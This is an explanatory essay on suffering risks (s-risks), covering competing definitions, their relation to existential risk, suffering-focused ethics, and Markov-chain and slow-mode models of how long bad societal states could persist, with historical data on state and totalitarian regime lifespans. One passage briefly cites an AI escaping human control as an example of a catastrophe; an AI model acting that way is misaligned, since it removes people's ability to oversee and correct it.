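# Could large-scale suffering persist in a long-lived future?

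## What is an s-risk?

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, meaning far more than the world has seen so far. The standard examples are hypothetical and set in the distant future. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) lists a malevolent totalitarian dictator, computer simulations whose inhabitants can feel pain, and the spread of wild animals and their hardships to other planets.

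The idea of an s-risk grew out of an older discussion about existential risk, a concept that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 to cover risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, focused instead on suffering. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering* he argued that settling space would probably increase total suffering, and that people who care about this should try to make a spacefaring future go well instead of opposing it. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who date that essay to 2013, credit him with more or less coining the term for such risks. They made the case at greater length in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They argued that people who discussed the long-term future tended to consider only extinction and utopia, and so overlooked the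 possibility that humanity survives and things go badly.

In 2017 Max Daniel presented the idea at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Baumann published his introductory texts the same year. The literature is young and small, and much of it consists of essays and talks that were not published in journals.

### Two definitions

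Definitions of the term differ. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, described an outcome with severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. This historical definition measures the future against the past. Althaus and Gloor's essay at first used much the same wording. The Center on Long-Term Risk later replaced it with a forward-looking definition, and the essay now refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means "significant relative to expected future suffering". Baumann's FAQ gives the forward-looking definition near the top and the historical one further down, without comment.

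The historical definition is easy to understand but broad. Suppose humanity settles a great many planets, each roughly like Earth today, with the same mixture of good and bad lives. Given enough planets and time, the total suffering would vastly exceed everything in Earth's past, yet many people would call this an ordinary future, and some would call it a good one. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours runs into the same difficulty in its profile *'S-risks'*. Its staff think the future may well contain vastly more suffering than the past, simply because far more individuals may be alive, but they note that people who talk about s-risks often mean only outcomes so bad that extinction would be preferable. How likely s-risks are therefore depends heavily on which definition is used.

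The forward-looking definition compares the suffering an event would cause with expected future suffering, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance to a future with 10^15 units of suffering and a 1% chance to one with 10^22 units. The expected amount is about 10^20 units, nearly all of it from the unlikely bad case. That bad case contains a hundred times the expected amount, so it clearly counts as an s-risk. An event that added 10^16 units might exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, but it would not count because it would be only a ten-thousandth of the expected amount. For a second person, who rules out the bad case and expects about 10^15 units, an improbable event that added 10^16 units would be an s-risk because it would be ten times the expected amount.

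Under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, two people can agree on every detail of an event and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because they forecast the rest of the future differently. The more suffering someone expects, the more an event must involve to qualify. The advantage of this definition is that it ties the term to priorities. Althaus and Gloor count only "action-relevant" suffering, which people could do something about, so any suffering that meets their definition is a sizeable share of what anyone could hope to prevent. The historical definition is more useful for questions about how long a bad state might last, because its standard of comparison doesn't depend on forecasts.

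### How s-risks relate to existential risks

Althaus and Gloor illustrate the difference between s-risks and existential risks with a future that contains 10^35 happy individuals, to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk because it creates far more miserable lives than Earth has ever held. But there are still ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, and it would be odd to say that humanity (or whatever succeeds it) had drastically lost its potential. So the event is not necessarily an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor add in a footnote that some potential has been wasted in a weak sense, because the future would have been even better if the 10^25 had been happy too.

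In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and an affiliate of the Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks that such mixed outcomes should count as disasters, despite how much good they contain. He reports that writers on s-risks generally include them as long as the severe suffering is vast. The majority's happiness does not reduce the minority's suffering, and whether it makes up for that suffering is a moral question that the definition leaves open.

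Existential risks and s-risks overlap only partly, and Baumann gives an example of each combination. An artificial intelligence that escapes human control could be both, while a utopia is neither. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without any suffering. "Suffering subroutines", parts of useful computer programs that happen to feel pain, could exist in large numbers inside an otherwise thriving civilisation, which would make them an s-risk but not an existential risk.

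Baumann adds that whether s-risks are existential risks depends on what "potential" means. If humanity's potential is a cosmic future free of severe suffering, every s-risk threatens it and is therefore an existential risk by definition. Daniel originally introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. In 2019 he or his colleagues qualified this in the published talk, adding that anyone who would accept a universe of one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness as humanity's full potential has to admit that some s-risks are not existential risks. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it matters in practice because people who take "existential risk" to mean only extinction will leave s-risks out.

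Permanence is part of the meaning of existential risk, but neither definition of s-risk requires it. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers whatever would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and he kept the word "permanent" when he revised it in 2012 (*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Effective Altruism Forum). A civilisation might inflict suffering on a vast scale for a million years, then stop, recover and flourish for a billion more. This could be an s-risk, but it would hardly be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's terms, because the civilisation's potential would be largely intact.

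Daniel illustrates the same point with a toy example. Suppose engineers could guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI could wipe out humanity long before then, but it would prevent any s-risk that needed more than a thousand years to build up.

### Who works on s-risks, and who has reason to care

Two organisations specialise in s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk was called the Foundational Research Institute when Daniel spoke for it in 2017. It says on its current *Research* page that its goal is to address worst-case risks from the development and use of advanced AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering has a broader focus and also studies the ethical views that would make s-risks a priority. In its 2022 profile, 80,000 Hours put the number of people worldwide working explicitly on reducing s-risks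 at fewer than 50.

Most of these people hold some version of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni describes the main variants in the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Under the milder ones, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces much more good. Stricter views, such as some forms of negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of good can make up for the worst kinds of suffering. DiGiovanni also discusses a related view called the Asymmetry, which says that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. A person can accept the Asymmetry without giving suffering priority over happiness among those who already exist.

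People who don't hold these views also have some reason to care about s-risks, since almost every moral outlook treats involuntary suffering as bad, other things being equal. People disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. Baumann describes a simple way, which he attributes to Althaus, to separate the moral part of that disagreement from the factual part. One ratio measures how heavily a person weighs suffering against happiness, and another measures how much suffering she expects in the future for each unit of happiness. The higher the product of the two, the stronger her case for working on s-risks rather than extinction risks.

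To see how this works, take someone who thinks that a unit of suffering is ten times as bad as a unit of happiness is good. If she expects a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering, the product is 10 × 1/100, or 0.1. By her own lights the future is well worth having, and she will probably want to protect it from extinction first. If she expects only five units of happiness for each unit of suffering, the product is 2, and her priorities are likely to reverse although her values have not changed at all. The factual ratio can therefore do as much work as the moral one. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately put future happiness at a million times future suffering, a figure that they consider far too high. (The calculation leaves out how easy each risk is to reduce, which could also tip the balance.)

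Knutsson reaches a similar concern through the ethics of risk, which deals with when one person may expose another to danger, rather than through a general theory such as utilitarianism. A driver may be justified in slightly raising the risk to pedestrians by speeding to hospital with a badly injured passenger, but not by speeding to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. Knutsson argues that people who would risk extreme suffering for some in order to create additional happy lives for others are closer to the second driver. He is not neutral, since he doubts that positive value exists, but the argument about the drivers does not depend on that doubt.

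Baumann argues in *S-risks: An introduction* (2017) that concern about s-risks requires only the belief that the probability of a very bad outcome is not negligible. Someone can believe this and still think that a future without suffering is quite possible.

### Number, intensity and duration

How much suffering a state of the world contains depends on how many beings suffer at any one time, how intensely they suffer, and how long the state goes on. As a first approximation:

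total suffering = number of beings suffering at a time × average intensity × duration

The formula is crude, because there is no agreed unit of intensity and some philosophers deny that the suffering of separate individuals can be added together. But it does show that duration is a separate factor. If population and misery stay constant, a state that lasts a thousand times as long contains a thousand times as much suffering.

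The usual presentation of s-risks tends not to treat duration separately. Following Bostrom, Daniel sorts risks by scope, which is how many individuals a risk affects, and severity, which is how bad the outcome is for each of them. Duration can increase both. Torture for the rest of a person's life is more severe than torture for a day, and a practice that continues for many generations has greater scope because it claims more victims. For a long-lived state, the effect on scope matters more, because each generation supplies new victims. Knutsson makes a related point about the ability to create new beings, which he regards as a basic risk factor. If the number of individuals were fixed, their lives might be horrible and very long, but the instances of severe misery would be limited compared with those in a world that keeps producing more individuals.

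Factory farming makes a useful worked example, since it is real, and since Daniel describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. According to DiGiovanni, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals in every year since 1970, and the yearly number had risen to about 70 billion by 2020. Suppose that it stayed there for a million years. The total would be 7 × 10^16 animals. (With a yearly figure of 80 billion it would be 8 × 10^16, which makes no difference to the argument.)

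If the yearly number of land animals killed by farming rose in a straight line between 1970 and 2020, the industry killed about 2 × 10^12 of them in those fifty years. At the 2020 rate, it would kill 35,000 times as many in a million years. Even if all the human misery in history outweighed the suffering of the animals killed so far many times over, the million-year state would still meet the test of "vastly" more suffering than all that has occurred on Earth.

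This example fails if wild animals' deaths involved anything like the suffering of a farmed animal's life, because the past would then already contain more suffering than a million years of factory farming would add. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years. Spread evenly over that period, the 7 × 10^16 deaths from a million years of factory farming come to 140 million a year, about as many animals as the meat industry now kills in eighteen hours. More wild animals than that almost certainly died in a typical year.

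Writers on s-risks do not settle which comparison they intend. DiGiovanni says that factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all historical suffering on Earth, which is hard to believe unless wild animals count for very little. Althaus and Gloor, however, say that evolution produced vast amounts of misery among wild animals. How much wild animals have suffered depends largely on whether small, short-lived creatures such as newly hatched fish can suffer, which nobody knows.

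The farming example looks small on a cosmic scale. To reach 10^25 animals, the number of unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's case, the industry would have to continue at its 2020 rate for about 1.4 × 10^14 years, some ten thousand times the age of the universe. Ten million planets that each farmed at that rate would get there in 14 million years. Duration can therefore greatly increase total suffering, but mostly in combination with large numbers, and only if the state lasts. DiGiovanni uses the term "persistent states" for conditions that the world, once in them, leaves only after a very long time, if ever. Few human institutions have lasted even two thousand years. The question is whether a society could remain in a condition that includes large-scale suffering for millions of years, long enough for the total to become astronomical.

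## What is a slow mode, and why would it dominate a long future?

In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, a mode is a pattern of change that grows or fades at its own rate. The slow mode fades most slowly, so it is what remains of a disturbance after the other modes have faded. "Slow mode" is not an established term among writers on s-risks. The closest idea in their work is in a 2020 essay by Baumann on the states in which civilisation might settle. The concept is useful because it separates the chance that a society enters a bad state from the time it would stay there, which are easy to confuse when discussing the long-term future.

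### Fast and slow modes

A house has two rooms with an open door between them. On a cold day, someone heats one room to 10 degrees above the outside temperature, leaves the other at the outside temperature, and turns the heating off. Air moves freely through the door, so the difference between the rooms soon disappears. The house as a whole loses heat only through its outer walls, which takes much longer. Suppose the difference shrinks exponentially at a rate of 4 per hour, and the average temperature above the outside shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per hour. After one hour, the difference has fallen from 10 degrees to about 0.2, so a visitor could hardly tell which room had been heated, while the average has fallen only from 5 degrees to 4.5.

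Any linear system whose disturbances die away without oscillating behaves like this, apart from some special cases. Its state at time t is a sum of fading patterns:

x(t) = c1 e^(-k1 t) v1 + c2 e^(-k2 t) v2 + ...

Each mode has a pattern, v, that covers both rooms, such as "both rooms equally warm" or "one room warmer than the other". Each c is the pattern's starting strength, and each k is the rate at which it decays. Mathematicians call v an eigenvector and -k its eigenvalue. The decay time, 1/k, is the time a mode takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. It is fifteen minutes for the difference between the rooms and ten hours for the average.

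A slower mode eventually overtakes a faster one, however strong the faster one is at first, unless the slower mode is completely absent at the start. Even if the difference between the rooms started out a thousand times larger than the average, the average would exceed it in less than two hours.

A slow mode always dominates the late future, but it has the largest total effect only if it does not start too weak. Over all time, a mode contributes c/k, its starting size divided by its fade rate. A mode that starts at 1 unit a year and fades at a rate of 10^-6 a year contributes a million units, while one that starts at 1,000 units a year and fades at a rate of 0.1 a year contributes 10,000. If the slow mode had started at a thousandth of a unit a year, it would have contributed only 1,000 units, less than the fast one.

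### Exit rates and Markov chains

Unlike a cooling house, a society may stay much the same for centuries and then change abruptly, at a time nobody can predict. A Markov chain represents such changes as random jumps between a list of states, with a fixed rate for each possible jump. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, use one to estimate how likely it is that humanity would by now have received a signal from another civilisation. Planets in their model move between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which civilisations can detect each other. They can also move back, for example from the Space Age to primitive life.

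In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state depends only on which state it is, so a society that has been there for 900,000 years is no more likely to leave next year than one that arrived yesterday. If the exit rate is q per year, the probability of still being there after t years is e^(-qt), and the average stay is 1/q years. At an exit rate of one in a million per year, the average stay is a million years, but about 10% of stays end within the first 105,000 years and about 37% last longer than the average.

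The quantity that fades in a Markov chain is therefore a probability. In a million copies of the same society, each copy would jump suddenly from state to state, while the share of copies in any one state would change smoothly. These shares obey a linear equation, dp/dt = Rp, where p lists the probabilities and R contains the rates, so they split into modes just as the warmth of the house did. *Fisher information of Markovian decay modes* (2014) gives the standard result for chains that can get from any state to any other. One eigenvalue of R is zero, and its mode is the distribution that the chain approaches in the long run, whatever its starting point. All the other eigenvalues have negative real parts, and their modes die away. The slow mode is the one whose eigenvalue has the negative real part closest to zero.

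### A worked example

Suppose humanity is now in an open period, when values and institutions can still change a great deal, and that such a period lasts 5,000 years on average. When it ends, society has a 1% chance of falling into a bad entrenched state, which contains large-scale suffering and has an exit rate of 10^-6 a year. The remaining 99% covers everything else, from extinction to a happy and stable civilisation. A society that leaves the bad state also moves to "everything else", where we assume for simplicity that it stays forever. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

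The expected time in the bad state is 1% of a million years, or 10,000 years, which is twice the length of the open period. If the exit rate were 10^-3 a year and the chance of entering were the same, the bad state would last a thousand years on average and the expected time in it would be only 10 years. This chain never returns to a state it has left, so its eigenvalues are the exit rates with a minus sign: -2 × 10^-4 for the open period, -10^-6 for the bad state and 0 for everything else.

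The probabilities develop as follows when the exit rate of the bad state is 10^-6:

| Years from now | Open period | Bad entrenched state | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.9% | 0.18% | 17.9% |
| 5,000 | 36.8% | 0.63% | 62.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.005% | 0.96% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.37% | 99.6% |
| 5,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.007% | 99.99% |

After about 23,000 years, society is more likely to be in the bad state than in the open period. But the probability of the bad state never reaches 1%, and most societies with these odds would never enter it. The bad state "dominates" only in that it takes up two thirds of the expected time before society reaches its final condition. Whether it also accounts for most of the expected suffering depends on how much suffering there is in "everything else", which lasts forever in this model.

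The result does not depend much on the assumption that society never gets a second open period. If society returned to an open period each time it escaped the bad state, with another 1% chance of falling back in, the expected time in the bad state would rise from 10,000 years to about 10,100. The assumed exit rate matters far more, and it is the number people know least about.

### When the exit rate is uncertain

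Nobody can measure the exit rate of a kind of society that has never existed. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to an exit rate of 10^-3 a year and a 10% probability to 10^-6. It is tempting to average the two rates, which gives about 9 × 10^-4 a year, and conclude that the state would last about 1,111 years. But this is a mistake, because the average duration depends on the average of 1/q and not on the average of q. The correct calculation is:

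0.9 × 1,000 years + 0.1 × 1,000,000 years = 100,900 years

This is about ninety times as long, and 99% of it comes from the possibility the person thought unlikely. With the 1% chance of entering the bad state, the expected time there is about 1,009 years instead of 11.

The longer a bad state survives, the more confident an observer should be that its exit rate is the low one, because most states with the high rate would be gone within a few thousand years. If the state had survived for 5,000 years, the probability that its exit rate was the low one would have risen from 10% to about 94%, and after 10,000 years it would be above 99.9%. The state need not have become any more stable, since its survival is evidence that it was stable all along. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the same point in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* about the rate at which the effects of present actions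 disappear. He notes that when this rate is unknown, the lowest possible rate increasingly determines what to expect at late times.

This is probably the best reason to take very long-lived states seriously without believing that they are likely. It is also a reason to distrust the resulting averages, because they depend on a probability and an exit rate that few people could claim to know. If the probability of the low exit rate were 0.1% instead of 10%, the mean duration would be only about 2,000 years. If the probability were 0.1% and the low exit rate were 10^-9, the mean would be about a million years.

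### Metastable states, attractors and permanent states

Within a state that lasts a million years, rulers die, languages change, and people may settle and abandon whole planets, but the features that define the state remain. Mathematicians call such a state metastable. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* loosely describes metastability as a situation in which moving between groups of states takes much longer than settling down within a group.

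Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply a similar idea to the whole world. They treat a persistent state as a region in the space of all possible conditions of the world, each specified in the finest detail. DiGiovanni uses the term in much the same sense. They use the idea to answer what they call the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that an action's expected effects fade so fast that the near future matters most. If the world has not yet settled into one of several persistent states, and people can now affect which one it enters, some effects of their actions will not fade quickly. Human extinction is their clearest example, because humans are very unlikely to evolve again.

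In *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains*, Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues proved that, for some chains, each metastable state has one small eigenvalue, very nearly the inverse of the average time until the system leaves for a more stable state. (They subtract the chain's transition matrix from the identity matrix, so their small eigenvalues are positive.) They also proved that the lifetimes follow the e^(-qt) curve very closely. Chemists can use such results to find the long-lived shapes of large molecules without simulating every movement of the atoms.

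One of their examples shows that small differences can produce enormous lifetimes. A ball in a hilly landscape receives random kicks and occasionally gets over a pass into the next valley. The average waiting time grows roughly exponentially with the height of the pass. If one valley holds the ball for about a thousand kicks, a valley twice as deep may hold it for about a million. If societies worked the same way, one state could last a thousand times as long as another without being a thousand times as well defended, but it is far from clear that they do. The proof covers only reversible chains, in which every jump is as frequent as the opposite jump once the chain has reached its long-run balance. History lacks this symmetry, since a society can burn its coal in a few centuries but cannot put it back at a comparable speed.

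A slow mode differs from an attractor, which is a state or cycle that a system approaches from many different starting points. The bad state in the worked example attracts only 1% of societies, but it produces the slow mode because so few leave it. Conversely, a society might be drawn into some condition from almost any starting point and be knocked out of it within a century.

A permanent state has an exit rate of exactly zero. In the worked example, "everything else" is permanent by assumption. In reality, extinction comes close, but a society is unlikely to be permanent if the universe cannot support life forever. Permanent states need not be attractors either. A pencil balanced on its tip would stay there if nothing disturbed it, but no pencil ends up in that position by itself.

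### When the slow mode is a cycle

A lasting pattern can also consist of repeated change. An eigenvalue may be a complex number, and *Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators* (2026) explains that its real part gives the rate of decay and its imaginary part the frequency of oscillation. *A Universal Description of Stochastic Oscillators* (2023) treats a noisy system as a robust oscillator if its slowest mode has a complex eigenvalue and the system completes many cycles before that mode fades. As the noise weakens, the pattern can approach a limit cycle, an exactly repeating loop that attracts nearby paths. *Asymptotic phase and amplitude for classical and semiclassical stochastic oscillators* (2021) states this assumption explicitly.

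Such a mode can fade while the cycle behind it continues. Suppose a thousand civilisations all begin a cycle of empire, collapse and recovery in the same year. At first they rise and fall together. Chance events then speed some up and slow others down, until an observer who knows only the starting date can no longer predict which phase any of them has reached. The shared rhythm has faded, but every civilisation may still be cycling. How long they continue depends on how often they leave the cycle altogether, and that exit rate can be far lower than the rate at which the rhythm fades.

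*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models cycles of collapse and recovery in ten possible futures and calculates the share of time in which each has a technological civilisation. A similar calculation could estimate the share of time that contains large-scale suffering. A civilisation that alternated between 600 years of cruel empire and 400 years of ruins for a million years would spend 600,000 years under empire, even though no single empire lasted more than 600 years.

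### Baumann's model of where civilisation might settle

Baumann's 2020 essay describes the state of the world with three quantities: the share of power that each value system holds, the degree to which the holders of different values cooperate, and the level of technology. The shares of power add up to 1. Cooperation runs from 0, where everyone acts purely out of self-interest, to 1, where all pursue a perfect compromise. Technology runs from 0, which he equates with extinction, to 1, where every physically possible technology is available. A rule f determines how the world changes at each step:

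s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

A fixed point is a state where f is zero, so nothing changes any more. One possibility is a "singleton", in which a single value system holds all the power. Another is a multipolar outcome, in which several value systems keep stable shares of power. If they cooperate fully, the result is much like a singleton with compromise values, but if they don't, conflict can continue indefinitely. Technology might stop at its maximum or get stuck at a lower level, and Baumann doesn't find the latter implausible.

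The same quantities might also cycle. In an earlier essay, *How can we influence the long-term future?*, he had set cycles aside as less plausible than a steady state, but by 2020 he saw no strong argument against them. He thought that values could well oscillate but that technology was less likely to, despite partial precedents such as the so-called Dark Ages.

If f is smooth, small deviations from a fixed point of this model follow an approximately linear rule, so they split into modes, each with its own decay rate. Cooperation might settle down within decades while the balance of power between value systems kept shifting for millennia. But the model has no chance events and therefore no exit rates. Baumann mentions a version with chance only in a footnote. The model therefore describes where a civilisation might settle but not how long it would stay there, which the worked example covers.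 It also doesn't include suffering unless someone adds an estimate of how much there would be under each combination of values, cooperation and technology.

Baumann himself doubts that civilisation must settle into a steady state. Many starting points can lead to an attractor, but the world has only one starting point, which may not lead to any attractor. Change could also slow down without ever stopping. If the rate of change fell in proportion to 1/t, as much change would occur between the years 1,000 and 1,000,000 as between the years 1 and 1,000. Biological evolution has continued for billions of years without reaching an equilibrium, although some species have changed very little. He acknowledges that over millions or billions of years a civilisation will probably reach a stable state by chance and then remain there. But he found it hard to see how values could become fixed in the foreseeable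 future. In the earlier essay he put the chance of a steady state within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction, at less than 50%.

### The area under a trajectory

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the future as a curve v(t), whose height is the value humanity realises at each moment. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, or its average height multiplied by its duration. If the curve is below zero, every additional year makes the total worse.

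Ord uses this picture to compare kinds of changes. A permanent loss of 1 unit of value per year adds up to a million units if humanity lasts a million years and a billion if it lasts a billion. Reaching every later stage of history one year earlier, however, is worth roughly the difference between humanity's value in its final year and its value this year, assuming the end date stays the same. That amount doesn't grow with the length of the future. For changes that fade, he multiplies the effect by a decay curve. If the decay is exponential, the area under the resulting curve is the initial effect divided by its decay rate, which is the c/k of the slow mode.

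He also suggests calling a change "lasting" if it continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future. A bad state that continued for a million years would be lasting in a future of five million years but not in one of a billion, though the amount of suffering would be the same.

The curve needs some adjustment for s-risks. If v(t) is happiness minus suffering, as it would be for a classical utilitarian, the curve may stay high throughout even if a minority is miserable, because the happiness of a thriving majority can outweigh that suffering. People who give priority to suffering could draw a separate curve for suffering alone. They would still have to accept that amounts at different times can be added together, which Ord's framework requires and some moral theories reject.

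The long tail of the curve also counts for much less if people discount the future simply because it is later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a million years of constant suffering would count as much as a hundred undiscounted years. Ord rejects this kind of discounting, as most moral philosophers do.

### How long a difference lasts

A state can last much longer than the difference anyone makes by preventing it. Tarsney examines this problem as a challenge to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what people ought to do. In his model someone spends $1 million to make it slightly more likely that the world will be in a good state S a thousand years from now. The benefit continues until a "nullifying event", which either ends S or brings S about where it was missing. After such an event it no longer matters which state the world was in to start with. If these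 events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(-rt), and the expected value of the intervention is

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(-rt) dt

where p is the change in the probability of S and v(t) is how much better S is than its absence, per year.

The rate r therefore combines movements in both directions. A low exit rate makes a bad state worse, but preventing an s-risk has a lasting effect only if good societies also rarely turn bad. Suppose that a bad state has an exit rate of 10^-6 a year but that good societies fall into it at a rate of 10^-4 a year. Then r is 1.01 × 10^-4, and keeping a society out of the bad state makes a difference for only about 9,900 years on average, although the bad state itself lasts a million. The difference fades sooner because a society that avoids the bad state today will probably fall into it later anyway.

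Tarsney compares an effort to prevent human extinction with a public health programme that produces 10,000 years of healthy life for the same money. In his steady state model, humanity remains on Earth and produces the same value each year for up to 500 million years. The extinction effort is the better use of the money only if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one event in 83 million years. In his cubic growth model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the volume it occupies. The threshold is then about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years.

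These thresholds depend on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including a p of only 2 × 10^-14. If p were 10^-10 and humanity produced a hundred times as much value each year, the threshold in the steady state model would rise to about 0.006. The thresholds are break-even points for one hypothetical grant, not estimates of how long a society would last.

The comparison between growing and constant populations is more directly relevant to s-risks. When r falls from 10^-3 to 10^-6 a year, the expected value of the project rises a thousandfold in the steady state model, but by a factor of about 10^11 in the cubic growth model. If a civilisation carried suffering with it as it spread, the expected total of suffering would be similarly sensitive to the exit rate, because a lower rate would add years when the civilisation was largest.

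Tarsney defends the constant rate as a cautious simplification. He points out that most of today's worst risks were unimaginable a century ago and that new ones may follow, so existential risk may not decline, as many people hope, once humanity has survived its present dangers. He tentatively concludes that longtermists should perhaps think in "thousands or millions" of years rather than billions or trillions. He also suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, since later generations can more easily undo such changes or reach them another way. This is a reason for some scepticism about social orders that last for millions of years.

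### What the simple picture leaves out

Real exit rates would change over time, and the direction of change can matter more than the starting point. Suppose a bad state begins with an exit rate of 10^-3 a year, so it would last a thousand years on average if the rate stayed constant. If the rate halves every thousand years as the rulers consolidate their power, the state has about a 24% chance of never ending. If the rate doubles every thousand years, perhaps because the society is using up something it needs, half of such states end within 570 years, and practically none last 5,000.

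An exit rate is also the sum of the rates of all the ways out. A regime might be almost immune to rebellion and still face a succession crisis once every 10,000 years, with a 10% chance that the crisis brings it down. This alone adds 10^-5 per year to the exit rate and cuts an average duration of a million years to about 91,000. To last a million years, a society would need more than a single very strong mechanism of control, because it would have to close off every way out likely to be taken sooner, including those nobody has thought of.

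History is not linear either, but that alone does not rule out a Markov chain, whose probabilities obey a linear equation even when the events themselves are abrupt and complicated. The chain does need a complete list of states and fixed rates between them, and history keeps adding to the list. Someone who drew up such a chain in the year 1000 would not have included industrial society. Grouping many different societies together as "the bad state" is also a problem, because some will be more fragile than others, and the chance of leaving will then depend on the past as well as the current state. The worked example can show how strongly the result depends on durability, but it cannot provide a forecast.

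Finally, the argument also applies to good states. Suppose that every entrenched state eventually gives way to a new open period of 5,000 years, and that 99% of open periods end in a good state and 1% in a bad one. If both kinds of state have an exit rate of 10^-6 a year, society spends about 1% of its time in bad states. If good states have an exit rate of 10^-3 a year and bad ones 10^-6, society spends about 63% of its time in bad states. With the rates reversed, the share is 0.001%. Durability by itself is therefore no reason to expect a future full of suffering. A pessimist also has to explain why bad states would be harder to leave than good ones, or why open periods would end in bad states much more often than the 1% assumed here.

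## What could keep a society in one state for millions of years?

To stay in one state for a million years on average, a society would need a yearly chance of leaving it of only one in a million. As far as anyone knows, no society has come close. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. Foreign rivals invade or show that life can be better elsewhere, and new technologies upset the balance of power. The case for very long-lived states is that future technology could end all of these sources of change. Most versions of this argument rely on advanced AI.

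### How long past states lasted

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied the lifespans of 324 states using survival analysis, a method from medicine that tracks how the risk of death changes with age. The average lifespan was about 200 years, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). The researchers left out states after 1800, partly because some still exist and partly because they think modern states behave differently.

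Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. A state's risk of ending, by contrast, rises for about two centuries and then stays roughly constant, according to the researchers' summary quoted on the website Resilience.

The simple Markov chain assumes that a society's risk of leaving its current state is constant. If that risk stayed at 1 in 200 per year, the chance of the state lasting a million years would be e^(-5000), or about 1 in 10^2171. The risk would have to be 5,000 times lower for the state to last a million years on average.

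But the states in the sample were not all equally fragile. If they had all faced the same annual risk of 1 in 200, there would have been only a 1.5% chance that any of the 324 reached 2,000 years. Scheffer and colleagues report that some states persisted for millennia, so these were probably sturdier than most. An earlier study of 22 Chinese dynasties, which *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* criticises for its narrow focus, found a power law, a pattern in which extreme lifespans are rare but much more common than under a constant risk. If the chance of reaching a given age were inversely proportional to that age after the first century, one state in ten would reach 1,000 years and one in 10,000 would reach a million. We cannot infer from 22 dynasties that any such pattern holds for a million years.

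The lifespan of a state is also a poor predictor of how long the practices within it will last. Slavery outlived many of the states that practised it. For s-risks, the relevant exit rate is the rate at which the harmful practice ends, and a practice can survive repeated conquests and changes of dynasty.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Totalitarian regimes try to control practically every part of their subjects' lives, usually to remake human nature. The main ones did not last long. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. Soviet communism lasted 74 years and was far less murderous after Stalin's death. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

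In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He admits that there are few cases, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically one data point, but he thinks totalitarianism could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he started an avoidable war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their regimes were very secure while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that their regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

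So succession was the weak point, especially because senior officials, who were the most likely to see that the rest of the world was richer and happier, lost faith in their own system. A regime could isolate itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would eventually fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals and no outside world to compare itself with. It could stagnate safely, and stagnation might help, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against dangerous change. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, though each additional state would raise the risk that one of them liberalised.

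Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make much difference, because the danger to a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party rather than from ordinary dissidents. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify such sceptics, and about drugs that could keep leaders alive. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* gives surveillance a larger role, because surveillance might make resistance impossible to organise. Technology can also help people resist. Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' older profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, mentions the internet and encrypted messages, although he thinks there is a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

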